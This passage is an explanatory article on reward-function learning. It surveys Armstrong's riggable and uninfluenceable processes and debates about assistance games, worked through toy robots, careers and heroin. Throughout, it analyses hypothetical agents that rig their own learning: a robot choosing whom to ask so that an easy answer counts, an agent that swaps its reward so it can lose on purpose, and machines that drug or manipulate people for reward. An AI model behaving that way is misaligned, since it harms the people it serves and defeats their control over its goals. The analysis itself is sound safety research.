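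The robot's behaviour changes too. Suppose the designer leaves the starting probability at 1/2. Asking the adult is now certain to produce "cook" and is worth 0.75, compared with 0.6 for asking the infant and 0.45 for cooking without asking. So the robot walks to the adult and asks, even though it already knows the answer. Cooking without asking would have earned it 0.95 instead of 0.75 under R-cook, and −0.05 instead of −0.25 under R-wash. The robot has therefore picked a plan that is certain to be worse than another under every reward function it is learning about, which an unriggable learner never does.

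If the robot knows that the adult wants it to wash, asking the adult is worth only 0.25, so the robot asks the infant instead, which gives it an even chance of hearing "cook". If there were no infant, the robot would cook without asking anybody, which would be worth 0.45 by its own score and −0.05 by the adult's wishes.

Changing the starting probability to match what the robot knows only partly fixes this. When the adult wants cooking, the robot starts with R-cook at 1 and cooks at once, as it should. When the adult wants washing, the robot starts with R-cook at 0 and could earn 0.45 by washing at once. But going to the infant still has an even chance of making cooking the right job, and that plan is worth 0.6. So the robot goes to the infant even though it knows what the adult wants, and the trip is worth 0.10 by the adult's wishes.

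The robot can prefer to ask the infant even when it isn't certain what the adult would say. If the starting probability is again 1/2, and p is the probability that the adult would say "cook", then asking the adult is worth 0.25 + 0.5p to the robot and asking the infant is worth 0.6. The robot therefore asks the adult if p is above 0.7 and the infant if p is below 0.7. It is now choosing whom to ask partly for the answer it expects to get, and no longer by walking distance alone.

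Armstrong and colleagues found both kinds of behaviour in their experiment. They compared the learner with an agent whose rule counts the mother's answer as correct whether or not anyone asks her. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the comparison agent went straight to the money and earned 9.9, while the learner walked to the mother first and earned 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the learner avoided them and took the money, scoring 4.9 by its own count because it still gave banking a probability of one half. Under the correct reward function it scored −0.1, and it could have scored 0.9 by going directly to the stethoscope.

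This is the same agent as in *Cake, or death!*, which could predict its programmer's answer but gave the prediction no weight. *Reward function learning* notes that any information about the answers could cause the same trouble, so a designer would want a process that stays unriggable whatever else the robot finds out. Armstrong's 2015 paper similarly required balance conditional on any fact. The 2018 post says this idea is hard to express directly in a model with hidden states, and instead uses a definition based on the hidden facts themselves.

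### What is wrong with the rule

In the world where the adult wants cooking and the infant would say "wash", the rule makes cooking the right job if the robot goes east and asks the adult, but washing the right job if it goes west and asks the infant. The adult, the infant and the mess are the same in both cases, so the right job depends only on whom the robot asks.

The test for riggability misses this because it only measures averages. In an equally likely world, the adult wants washing and the infant would say "cook". Going west instead of east changes the right job from cooking to washing in one world and from washing to cooking in the other. The two changes cancel, so the average probability of R-cook stays at one half. The robot can't make cooking more likely to be right, but it does decide which job is right in half of the possible worlds, and it uses this to save itself two turns.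 Once the robot can predict an answer, the changes no longer cancel and the test detects the problem.

*Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes rigging as what happens when a machine causally influences the process it is supposedly learning about. (Wireheading means getting reward by tampering with whatever supplies it.) The robot in the infant's house can't change what either person would say, but it does influence whose opinion counts. This influence is easy to overlook if one checks only whether the robot can change people's answers.

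An agent that asks only when it needs information might avoid these problems. A commenter on *Reward function learning* proposed having the machine request the answers with the highest *value of information*, meaning the expected improvement in its decisions from having them. Asking a question whose answer it can already predict would then be pointless. Armstrong replied that this was "the entire problem" if the designer has programmed asking a human to serve as an endorsement of a course of action, rather than as a way to get information the machine needs.

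The value of the infant's answer depends on the robot's programming. For a robot that serves the adult, the answer has no value, because cooking has the higher expected reward whatever the infant says. Under the first-answer rule, an answer from either the infant or the adult raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.75, before subtracting the penalty for walking, so each answer appears to be worth 0.25. A robot that used this rule to compute the value of information would still go west.

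### When the robot cannot choose whom to hear

Suppose instead that the robot cannot avoid hearing one fixed person through the wall before it sets off. It can use the same rule, adopting the first answer and then stopping. If the person is the adult, the robot goes straight to the right job and earns 0.7 on average. If it is the infant, the robot still expects 0.7 but earns only 0.325 by the adult's wishes. This poor result comes from the designer's choice of whom the robot listens to. The robot has no choice of authority to exploit. Each of the four worlds now has a single right job, whatever the robot does next, and learning the answer in advance would give it no reason to find somebody else.

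In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong makes a similar point with the old puzzle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to know whether humans prefer cake or death. If it immediately asks a guard at random and takes the answer as the truth, Armstrong counts that as proper learning, even though the AI may learn the wrong thing. The answer still rules out two of the four possibilities. If the guard says "cake", either he is honest and humans prefer cake, or he is lying and humans prefer death.

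A more careful procedure is worse in this respect, because it lets the AI choose when and how to ask the question, and the AI can choose to suit itself. Suppose the AI asks a guard only once it is sure that guard is honest. If death is easier to provide and the guard who seems honest is likely to say "cake", the AI can put off becoming sure. A powerful enough AI could take control of the guard and force the answer "death".

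Asking at random would leave the domestic robot no way to exploit the choice in the infant's favour, but it wouldn't make the robot useful, because the infant would still get too much weight. If a coin toss sends the robot east or west, its average value to the adult is (0.5 + 0.225) / 2, or about 0.36, which is less than the 0.45 from cooking without asking anyone.

The same commenter suggested separating learning from acting in the machine's architecture, partly because this might give designers more control over how the machine gets information about people's values. Armstrong answered that a prior and an update rule for beliefs about preferences are "just another ρ", with no guarantee of being a good one. The commenter then gave a more specific case: a person supplies examples of situations along with how much they value each, and a program fits a function to those examples and nothing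 else. The commenter compared this to Netflix, which can't base its recommendations on someone's Blockbuster rentals unless it has the Blockbuster data. This would solve the infant problem, provided the machine had no say in who supplied the examples. If it could pick the person, or look for more examples while it worked, it could again choose the infant over the adult.

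## Learning only facts that the agent cannot change

A designer can take that choice away by deciding in advance which job is right for every way the world might be. The robot still has to find out which world it is in, but nothing it does can change which job is right. Armstrong calls this kind of learning process *uninfluenceable*.

### A verdict for every world

In the notation of Armstrong and colleagues, an environment μ (mu) determines how the world responds to the agent's actions. The possible worlds in the infant's house are four environments: cook/cook, cook/wash, wash/cook and wash/wash, with the adult's answer first. The designer adds a verdict η (eta), which gives each environment its own probabilities over the reward functions and does not depend on the agent's actions.

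The agent can't see which environment it is in, so it averages the verdicts, weighting each environment by how probable it is given the history:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the environments. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable if some η produces it in this way for every complete history. All the learning then happens in P(μ | h), which is ordinary Bayesian updating about facts.

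Suppose η follows the adult, so that R-cook has probability 1 in cook/cook and cook/wash, and 0 in the other two. If the adult says "cook", the robot rules out two worlds and becomes sure that cooking is right. If it hears only the infant, both of the adult's possible answers remain equally likely, and the probability of R-cook stays at 1/2. This robot values plans by the adult's wishes, so it walks to the adult and scores 0.5. It would go west instead if the infant agreed with the adult often enough.

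The set-up treats the infant's random answer as fixed before the robot moves. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) shows that designers can always model chance this way. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that sees only part of the state. Over any finite number of turns, it is equivalent to a deterministic model in which all the uncertainty is about the initial state. For example, a coin toss on turn five becomes a fact about how the coin will land, which is fixed from the start but unknown.

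Armstrong's first definition, in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (2017), relied on this idea. It required the right reward function to depend only on the initial state, in the original model or a suitably equivalent one. The paper was concerned with an agent that finds real learning too slow. The agent can wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. A rule that learns only from the human is uninfluenceable. If the rule accepts the random pick just as readily, the agent can influence what it learns, even though each reward function is equally likely either way.

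### Why no verdict fits the infant rule

No η corresponds to the rule of adopting the first answer. To see why, suppose one did, and let η(cook/wash) be the probability it assigns to R-cook in the world where the adult says "cook" and the infant says "wash".

If the robot asks the adult and hears "cook", it is equally likely to be in cook/cook or cook/wash, and the rule sets R-cook to 1. So

½ · η(cook/cook) + ½ · η(cook/wash) = 1.

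A probability can't be more than 1, so η(cook/wash) must be 1.

If the robot asks the infant and hears "wash", it is equally likely to be in cook/wash or wash/wash, and the rule sets R-cook to 0. So

½ · η(cook/wash) + ½ · η(wash/wash) = 0.

A probability can't be less than 0, so η(cook/wash) must be 0. It can't be both, so no η exists.

Armstrong and colleagues give this proof for the child who asks a parent about careers. The contradiction comes entirely from worlds where the parents disagree. If they always agree, the same rule is uninfluenceable, because either parent's answer tells the child which of two worlds it is in. When the experimenters made the parents agree, the first-answer learner and the learner that counted only the mother's answer both went to the father, who was nearer, and earned 5.2.

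The paper also describes an unriggable process that lets an agent reverse its goal. An agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its colour. Normally it gets the reward function that favours its own side, but before the toss it can choose to swap the two reward functions, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the probability of getting the reward function that favours white is one half whether or not the agent swaps. The agent still chooses to swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

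In a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, Ryan Carey suggested using terms from causal statistics to compare an unriggable process to a treatment with no average effect, and an uninfluenceable process to a treatment with no effect on any individual. A drug that cures half its patients and harms the other half equally could have no average effect, even though it affects every patient. In the infant's house, the possible worlds correspond to the patients, and going west has opposite effects in the two worlds where the people disagree.

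### Why uninfluenceable implies unriggable

A process that passes the individual test must also pass the average one. Whatever the robot plans to do, conservation of expected evidence holds for its beliefs about the environment, so the average of its future values of P(μ) equals its present value. Since η is constant within each environment, the expected final probability of a reward function R, starting from a partial history h, is

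Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h).

The policy doesn't appear in this expression, so no policy can change it.

Armstrong's 2018 and 2020 definitions of "unriggable" look different. The 2018 definition constrains ρ at every point in the history, while the 2020 one compares only the averages that ρ gives at the end.

Each definition implies the other. Under the 2020 version, the final result the robot expects partway through a history is the same whatever it does next, so we can define its opinion at that point as this expected result. That opinion conserves expected evidence and does not depend on the policy, as the 2018 version requires. Conversely, if the opinion conserves expected evidence under every policy, the expected final result equals the present opinion whatever the robot does next.

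The two definitions still differ slightly because the 2020 one averages reward functions, not probabilities. An agent that gives R-cook and R-wash even odds has the same average reward function as an agent that is certain of a single function, half R-cook and half R-wash. The 2020 definition treats these two cases as equal, but the 2018 definition doesn't. If R-cook and R-wash are the only candidates, the average determines the probabilities, so the definitions agree.

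*Reward function learning* proves in an appendix that an agent whose learning process is unriggable can score each event using its current probabilities instead of waiting until the end. If a pizza is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0 when the robot cooks it, the robot can count it as 1/2 right away. The robot will later learn which value is correct, but the expected value of that later score is still 1/2. So the robot can learn by ordinary step-by-step methods such as Q-learning, and unlike the robot with levers, it has no reason to use turns justifying what it has already done.

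### When unriggable implies uninfluenceable

The infant rule is unriggable but influenceable, so an unriggable process is not always uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a weaker result, that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a different set of environments. Under both processes, the observations have the same probabilities and each complete history leads to the same average reward function.

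The paper summarises the condition as a sufficiently large set of possible environments. For a single question, the infant's house already has all four deterministic environments that two people to ask and two possible answers allow, so the problem is not a lack of environments. The theorem avoids the impossibility proof by allowing new reward functions. The paper's verdicts, translated from careers to chores, are these.

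| World (adult/infant) | Reward function that counts as right |
|---|---|
| cook/cook | 3/2 R-cook − 1/2 R-wash |
| cook/wash | 1/2 R-cook + 1/2 R-wash |
| wash/cook | 1/2 R-cook + 1/2 R-wash |
| wash/wash | 3/2 R-wash − 1/2 R-cook |

If the adult says "cook", the robot is in cook/cook or cook/wash, and the average of those two verdicts equals R-cook. If the infant says "wash", the robot is in cook/wash or wash/wash, and the average equals R-wash. The impossibility proof assumed that each verdict was a mix of R-cook and R-wash with weights between 0% and 100%, but here R-cook gets a weight of 150% in one world and −50% in another. The verdicts are also strange descriptions of what anybody wants, since the right reward function penalises a clean floor when both people would say "cook".

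Another solution is to change the possible worlds. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* (2021) does this by adding a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has decided which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might have, and the child can learn which one is real by asking either parent. The child hears "banker" or "doctor" with the same probabilities as before, so it can't tell from one answer whether there is a ghost.

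Neither construction changes the robot's behaviour. The matching process has the same average reward function after every history, so the same policies are optimal, and the robot still goes to the infant. In the table's version, its plan is worth 1.35, 0.10, 0.35 and 0.60 in the four worlds, which again averages 0.60. An uninfluenceable process could therefore justify the robot's behaviour, but only if the adult and infant have very odd wishes or a ghost speaks through them.

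The ghost matters when the robot learns something extra. Finding one parent's diary would usually make the ordinary two-parent process riggable, but finding the ghost's diary would change the child's expectations about both parents equally, so the process with the ghost would stay unriggable. The post concludes that a process must be uninfluenceable if it stays unriggable whatever else the robot learns. This makes uninfluenceability a good substitute for the stricter condition in Armstrong's 2015 paper.

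### Giving up reward for certain

The weaker property still rules out the worst behaviour of the robot with levers, which was to choose a plan that was worse under every reward function it was learning about. Armstrong and colleagues say that one policy *sacrifices reward with certainty* to another if, under every reward function that ρ might select, all of its possible outcomes are worse than all of the other's. They prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process, acting optimally, never follows such a policy.

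For each reward function, the proof uses a threshold that lies between the scores of the two policies. In the house with levers, stopping after cooking earns 0.95 under R-cook and −0.05 under R-wash, while going on to pull the "cook" lever earns 0.80 and −0.20, so thresholds of 0.9 and −0.1 work. If the process were unriggable, both policies would end with the same average probabilities for R-cook and R-wash. At even odds, the average threshold would be 0.4 for both policies, so stopping would score above it and pulling the lever would score below it. The argument fails here because the lever makes R-cook certain, which raises the second policy's average threshold to 0.9. That policy's score of 0.80 is below its threshold but still higher than the 0.45 from stopping.

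In a simpler example, the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions. The child asks her because banking is still worth 9 and medicine only 1. But asking the father would have been better by 1 whichever career was right.

The paper also proves a converse. If a process is riggable, someone could replace its reward functions with others, in a way that preserves weighted averages, so that the optimal policy sacrifices reward with certainty. For example, action A might lead on average to one reward function and action B to another. If the first is replaced with a function that gives 1 for A and 2 for B, and the second with one that gives −1 for A and 0 for B, then B is better by 1 under both. But the agent judges A by the first function and B by the second, so it compares 1 with 0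 and chooses A. The heroin example works the same way with different numbers.

A riggable process may not behave this badly with the reward functions it actually has, but a process that avoids the sacrifice can still be unsafe. The robot that asks the infant, for example, never sacrifices reward with certainty, because the shorter walk leaves the adult better off when the two people agree.

### Using what a person would have said

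Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π and uses what ρ would have concluded if the agent had followed it. For each environment, the verdict is

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ),

where the sum runs over complete histories. The agent is free to act differently, but the right reward function still depends on the history that the default would have produced.

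They explain the idea with an envelope. If someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can only find out what was written. If it is told to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write in an easy one. The repaired instruction is to maximise the reward function that somebody would have put in the envelope an hour from now *if nobody had turned the agent on*. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

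The agent that counted only the mother's answer in the career experiment was built this way. Its default policy was to walk east to the mother and end the episode. A different default policy would have made it rely on a different authority, as the example of the infant's house shows.

| Default policy | Right job when the two people disagree | What the robot then does | Value to the adult |
|---|---|---|---|
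| Ask the adult, then stop | The adult's choice | Asks the adult and obeys | 0.50 |
| Ask the infant, then stop | The infant's choice | Asks the infant and obeys | 0.225 |
| Toss a coin to choose whom to ask, then stop | Even odds | Cooks without asking | 0.45 |
| Stop immediately | Even odds | Cooks without asking | 0.45 |

All four processes are uninfluenceable. With the coin toss, each person's answer is partial evidence, but it is too weak to justify the walk. Asking the infant would be worth about 0.41 by the robot's own score, less than cooking straight away. If the default is to stop immediately, nobody ever answers, so the robot has nothing to learn.

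The repair therefore depends on a good default. In the comments on *Reward function learning*, Armstrong suggested using the policy of a pure learner, an agent that tries to learn the reward function but not to maximise it. He added that the challenge is to define such an agent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give an algebraic repair that makes a process unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable. After each action, it adds a correction to the reward function that keeps the average where the default policy would have put it. Suppose the default action guarantees that R-cook is the right reward function, while another action leads to R-cook or R-wash with even odds, depending on an observation. After the correction, observing "cook" gives 3/2 R-cook − 1/2 R-wash, and observing "wash" gives an equal blend of the two. The average is R-cook again, but a robot that observes "cook" now has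 a reason to keep the floor dirty, because R-wash has a negative weight.

Even a sensible default doesn't stop the system from changing the person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight objectives for systems whose users' preferences change. One objective, natural shifts, scores each moment by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This closely resembles Armstrong's repair, though the paper doesn't use his terms.

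One example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. Left alone, he would keep this ambition but never pursue it. If an assistant pushed him into it, he would come to dislike the life. The natural-shifts objective uses the preferences he would have had without the assistant, so the assistant does best by making him a poet and keeping him one, even though he would by then be unhappy with it every day. The assistant cannot change which preferences count, but it still has a reason to change the ones Derek has. The objective also gives the assistant no reason to help people improve their preferences beyond what would have happened anyway.

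### Uninfluenceable does not mean good

The definition requires some η but doesn't restrict which one. *Reward function learning* warns that a process that never learns anything is uninfluenceable, because it reaches the same conclusion in every world. A process that learns what the adult wants and does the opposite is also uninfluenceable. In the infant's house, a robot using that process would walk to the adult, listen, and do the other job, which is worth −0.25 to the adult every time. By the robot's own score, the plan is worth 0.5, the same as obeying the adult. "Always obey the infant" is uninfluenceable too, and it sends the robot west, as the first-answer rule did.

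Armstrong explains in *Learning and manipulating learning* that observable facts don't establish preferences by themselves. Somebody has to supply the link from "the adult said cook" to "cooking is right", and a bad link can be as stable as a good one. The mathematics can show that a robot is learning about something outside its control, but not whether that thing is worth learning about.

A reader of that post raised a different objection. Suppose the reward function counts how often the human teacher smiles, and ρ gives it probability 1 after every history. The process is both unriggable and uninfluenceable, yet the agent has a strong reason to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The reader concluded that the property is weaker than its name suggests, and proposed adding constraints based on a model that separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.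 The reader is right about the name, because uninfluenceability stops an agent from choosing its reward function, but if that function concerns a person, the agent can still earn reward by manipulating that person.

Good learning processes often fail the test. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot with an incentive to reveal a password. Its learning process is uninfluenceable as long as the bot only checks what users type or asks them for the password. Once the bot can tell users things, it can change whether someone knows the password.

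Human feedback usually has the same weakness, since what people say depends partly on what the machine does. *Reward function learning* counts most versions of approval-directed agents among the riggable designs. It may also be unclear which fact about a person the machine should learn. Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagreed about whether human values exist at the start of the process. One thought that everyday preferences, such as wanting to have a nice time, probably exist by then, but that people form coherent views about the long-run future only by reflecting. Another replied that such values are already implicit in the algorithm the brain runs. If the first commenter is right, there is no initial fact about those views for η to use, and a designer would have to specify which process of reflection counts.

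Armstrong and colleagues accept that their standard is demanding. A process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, so designers of an uninfluenceable process have to get a lot right in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". The researchers suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct. Armstrong had already written in 2018 that designers might accept a little rigging in exchange for other good qualities, and that measuring and controlling it would be useful research.

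## Whether a correct Bayesian agent could have the problem

Paul Christiano doubted that building a value learner in the ordinary Bayesian way would produce a rule like "adopt the first answer". He, Armstrong and Jessica Taylor, who was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about this in 2016, and Armstrong returned to the argument with other researchers in 2020.

### The case that steering cannot pay

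Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, claimed that an assistance game does not protect people from manipulation. If the robot models the person as perfectly rational and can predict and influence what the person does, he wrote, it can force the person to confirm, in words or actions, that some easily satisfied reward function is the right one.

Christiano asked whether anyone had ever seen an implementation that would do this. He raised the same objection as he had to the forced "home" answer. In a natural model, people's words depend on preferences they already have and the machine can't influence, so the learning process is uninfluenceable.

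Christiano thought this held even if the model was wrong. Suppose a designer mistakenly treats people as perfectly reliable, so that anyone who says they like death really does, and the machine could easily get someone to say it. If the machine treats the words as proof of a fixed preference, then under its own model it can't affect what the person says, so it has no reason to try. If its model includes its ability to produce the words at will, it won't treat them as proof. Christiano wrote that he "literally cannot construct any Bayesian agent that exhibits this behavior". The two ways he saw to get it were to write the update rule by hand instead of deriving it from a model, as with the first-answer rule, or to let the machine's actions cause the preferences, as with the levers.

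*Value learners & wireheading* suggests deliberately building a machine that forecasts changes to its values using a model that leaves out any effect of its own actions on those changes. Any such model would do, even an inaccurate one. The post admits that this is "a sort of weird doublethink", because the machine would judge its plans as if they had no effect on its values, even when it could otherwise predict one.

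Laidlaw and colleagues make a recent version of Christiano's claim. They say that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward function and not on human feedback. That describes the game correctly, but the assistant has to plan using the reward it expects, and its model of the human determines that expectation.

Armstrong replied to Christiano that he had nothing against the Bayesian approach but had not seen a decent proposal for it. Christiano agreed that specifying how observations relate to preferences is very difficult. He thought Armstrong should therefore criticise inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) directly for taking a model of that relationship for granted.

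### Heroin, with one model and with two

Taylor tested Armstrong's claim with an example in which a machine chooses whether to give someone heroin. Giving it is worth 5 if the person likes heroin and −5 if they dislike it, while not giving it is worth 0. The machine starts with a 40% probability that the person likes heroin and a 60% probability that they dislike it. After the machine acts, the person says whether they like heroin. The machine models this report as correct 80% of the time, whether or not the person has had the drug.

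Before it hears anything, the machine expects giving heroin to be worth

0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1,

so it doesn't give it. The report it would hear afterwards doesn't alter this. The machine expects a "yes" with probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. A "yes" would raise its probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32 / 0.44, or about 0.73, and make the injection look worth about +2.3. A "no" would lower the probability to 0.08 / 0.56, or about 0.14, and make the injection look worth about −3.6. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average exactly −1 again.

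In reality, someone who has just had heroin may be almost certain to ask for more. Taylor's machine doesn't know this. To get the behaviour Armstrong feared, she had to give the machine a second model. The first, Q, interprets what the person says, using the 40% prior and the 80% accuracy. The second, P, accurately predicts what the person will say. The machine then scores each action a by

Σ P(y | a) · Σ Q(U | y, a) · U(a),

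where y is the person's report and U is a candidate reward function. If P is certain that an injected person will say "yes", the score for injecting is +2.3, and the machine goes ahead.

| Machine | Chance of "yes" after heroin | Score for giving heroin | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, reports 80% accurate | 0.44 | −1 | Abstains |
| Separate predictor, same interpreter | 1 | +2.3 | Gives heroin |
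| One model that knows everyone says "yes" after heroin | 1 | −1 | Abstains |

The last row adds a machine to Taylor's example. This machine predicts the "yes" as well as the two-model machine does, but it also takes into account that people who dislike heroin would say the same thing. The answer is therefore no evidence either way, and the machine's probability stays at 40%. So accurate prediction does no harm as long as the machine uses the same knowledge to interpret the answer. The two-model machine goes wrong well before its predictor is certain, because it gives the drug whenever P's probability of a "yes" is above about 61%, while Q's is 44%.

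Taylor's formula has the same form as the sum in Dewey's value learner, with P forecasting the history and Q in place of the learning process ρ. The agent gains from steering when P and Q disagree. The commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* who proposed the earlier heroin example noticed a symptom of this, and thought it was wrong that the agent "knows" how its own action will change its estimate.

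Taylor said she knew of nobody who had advocated the two-model design, and that if this was Armstrong's target, he wasn't criticising IRL or assistance games. Armstrong replied, "No, that's not it!" He described P as purely predictive and useless for finding out what people value, and Q as the part that infers values from behaviour. He did want both models, but he didn't think his argument depended on a conflict between them. Christiano still wondered why anyone would use two. If Q predicts people badly, the designer needs a better Q, and adding P doesn't improve it.

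A machine can end up with two models unintentionally. In 2020 Rohin Shah, who was then preparing a paper on assistance games, described a system with an "estimator" that infers the reward function by a fixed rule and an "actor" trained to score well on the inferred reward. The actor can learn things about people that are missing from the estimator. Shah agreed with Armstrong that the best policy for such an actor is to rig the estimator. So although the two-model agent doesn't represent an assistance game well, it is a reasonable warning about systems whose planner learns more about people than the part that infers what they want.

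### When the agent assumes that people are rational

Armstrong's own argument needs only one human model. If someone points a gun at a person and tells them to say that they are maximally happy, a machine with a sensible model of humans concludes that the person is lying. But a machine that models people as always rational concludes that people really like being threatened this way. If it can predict the answer, it can draw this conclusion before it has threatened anybody.

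He worked this out formally in *Heroin model*, also from 2016. The machine either forces heroin on someone or leaves them alone. The person then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. In fact, people strongly seek heroin after it has been forced on them and mildly avoid it otherwise.

The candidate reward functions include five simple ones, such as "strongly dislikes heroin", and 20 *compound* ones, which assign one attitude to people who have had heroin forced on them and a different attitude to everyone else. In the model of human behaviour, people always act on their preferences. The machine has a single probability distribution over the reward functions and the person's behaviour, and treats the right reward function as a historical fact that it can't change.

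At first, the machine gives strong dislike and mild dislike a probability of 0.45 each. Forcing heroin on someone is worth −2 under the first and −1 under the second, and leaving them alone is worth 2 and 1. Even if all the remaining probability went to "strongly likes heroin", forcing it would be worth only

0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15,

while leaving the person alone would be worth 1.15. The machine leaves them alone.

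Then the machine learns how people behave in both situations. Only one of the 25 reward functions fits a rational person who behaves this way, and under it the person strongly likes heroin if it has been forced on them and mildly dislikes it otherwise. Forcing heroin on the person is then worth 2 and leaving them alone is worth 1, so the machine forces it on them.

This machine has updated correctly. It didn't choose its evidence to get a convenient answer, and according to its model of people, it is giving them what they have always wanted. The mistake is in that model, which leaves out the possibility that heroin overrides a person's earlier wants. More data on behaviour won't expose the mistake, because any behaviour looks rational under some compound reward function. Armstrong notes that getting better at predicting people made the machine behave worse.

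Taylor found this much clearer but objected to the comparison between 2 and 1. In a comment on *Heroin model*, she pointed out that the person doesn't decide whether the machine forces heroin on them, so their behaviour shows what they prefer within each situation but not which situation is better. One could subtract 1,000 from the value of everything that happens after forced heroin and predict the same behaviour. Subtracting 2 would be enough to make the machine leave the person alone, since forcing heroin would then be worth 0. The machine's choice among these functions depends on its prior, and Armstrong had included only the ones that favour heroin.

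Taylor suggested looking at cases where the person can affect which situation arises. Suppose the machine's action comes with some event X, and the person's preferences seem to depend on X. A rational person who was better off with X would try to cause it. If the person tries neither to cause nor to prevent X, the machine should conclude that the situations with and without X are about equally good, so it has no reason to interfere.

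Armstrong answered that he had originally been thinking of reward signals, so a frantic search for heroin would be evidence of how good heroin had been. Taylor asked why the search wasn't evidence of how bad it is to go without. Armstrong conceded the point. Another commenter on the post imagined a drug whose only effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. Nobody would gain from the first dose, but anyone who had taken it would have good reason to look for a second.

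Another commenter replaced the heroin with a sock. Someone who is given one sock and then looks for another behaves in the same pattern as the addict, but giving them the sock seems fine. The machine needs information beyond the pattern of behaviour to distinguish the two cases.

Armstrong also described the machine as acting as if it were changing people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Taylor disagreed, arguing that the machine might create addicts because they seek rewards so strongly, even if they demanded twice as much heroin as it could provide and were therefore harder to satisfy. After her objections, Armstrong still has an example of a correctly updating agent that harms someone because its model of humans is wrong, but he loses his reason for expecting such an agent to push people towards whatever is easiest to provide.

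### The argument about assistance games in 2020

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2020 and claimed that a prior over human preferences is of little use by itself, because nearly all of the difficulty lies in how to update it. An assistance game typically assumes that the person acts rationally, possibly with some noise. He argued that a machine with this assumption could again find that drugging people was the best policy.

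Shah asked him to imagine a large assistance game that models the world well but wrongly assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational. Someone computes the optimal policy for this game and uses it in the real world. The machine might give a person some heroin to find out whether they like it, conclude from the reaction that they love it, and supply much more. But it would not give the first dose *in order to* produce misleading evidence. The reward function in the game is unknown but fixed, so an optimal policy must satisfy conservation of expected evidence about it, which a policy that rigs the learning process violates.

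Shah's argument depends on the reward function staying fixed for a whole episode. If a person really starts to want heroin halfway through, the game can't represent the change, and Shah thought it unclear what the machine would do. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* had a similar worry that, if people's preferences plainly can be influenced, a prior that rules this out makes strange assumptions about the world and could make the machine unsafe or just very inefficient. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow the preferences in an assistance game to change from round to round, but they also prove fundamental limits on learning the best assistance in an adaptive setting.

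In a longer reply, Armstrong argued that a fixed reward function rules out less than it seems to. The machine that must find out whether its programmer wants cake or death could be given one fixed, compound reward function, in which cakes count if the programmer has said "cake" and deaths count if the programmer has said "death". It would then have nothing left to learn about what is valuable, so it couldn't rig its learning. But it would still try to get the programmer to say "death" if deaths were easier to produce than cakes.

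A ban on compound reward functions would exclude some reasonable ones. An operation may be good for a patient only if the patient has consented to it, but a machine with that reward function has a reason to talk the patient into consenting. Similarly, people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. This can be written as two preferences and a switch, or as a single preference about how much to eat at each level of hunger. Since the same reward function can be written either way, a designer can't exclude the compound ones by their form.

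Armstrong also argued that the problem can arise without one part of the machine tricking another. The part that learns facts and the part that learns preferences can both correctly predict that a person would refuse heroin beforehand and ask for more afterwards. If both parts treat the person as rational, they will search for a reward function that fits both facts, and may both arrive at one under which forcing heroin on the person is best.

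Another commenter thought this was truer of IRL than of assistance games. In an assistance game, the person is trying to help the machine and could tell it not to give them heroin. Armstrong accepted that this makes assistance games slightly safer. He expected the advantage to disappear with very capable machines, which could predict when people would object and find a case that nobody had thought to warn against.

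Shah had claimed only that an optimal policy for an assistance game won't rig the learning process *relative to that game's prior*, not that such games are automatically safe. The machine can still behave badly if its prior or its model of the human is bad, and Shah agreed that assuming people are rational while considering every possible reward function would probably be unsafe. Armstrong accepted the narrower claim and added a note to his reply saying that he seemed to have misunderstood Shah. He still warned that people can mistake a riggable process, such as the one in the cake-or-death example, for a Bayesian prior with an update rule.

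By the end, Shah and Armstrong disagreed about very little of the mathematics. Shah's claim is a version of the result that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable, and it holds even if the human model is false. It can therefore help explain why a machine misbehaves, but it gives no assurance about how the machine will treat people. Armstrong is right that the human model matters most for that.

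### Learning about values and people together

Armstrong's conclusion in 2020 was that a machine needs a *joint prior*, meaning a probability for every combination of a reward function and a human model. In Taylor's example, suppose the machine also thinks there is an even chance that heroin makes everyone say "yes", whatever they really like. Otherwise reports are 80% accurate, as before. If the machine now finds out that a particular person would say "yes" after an injection, the probability that this person likes heroin is

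(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.5.

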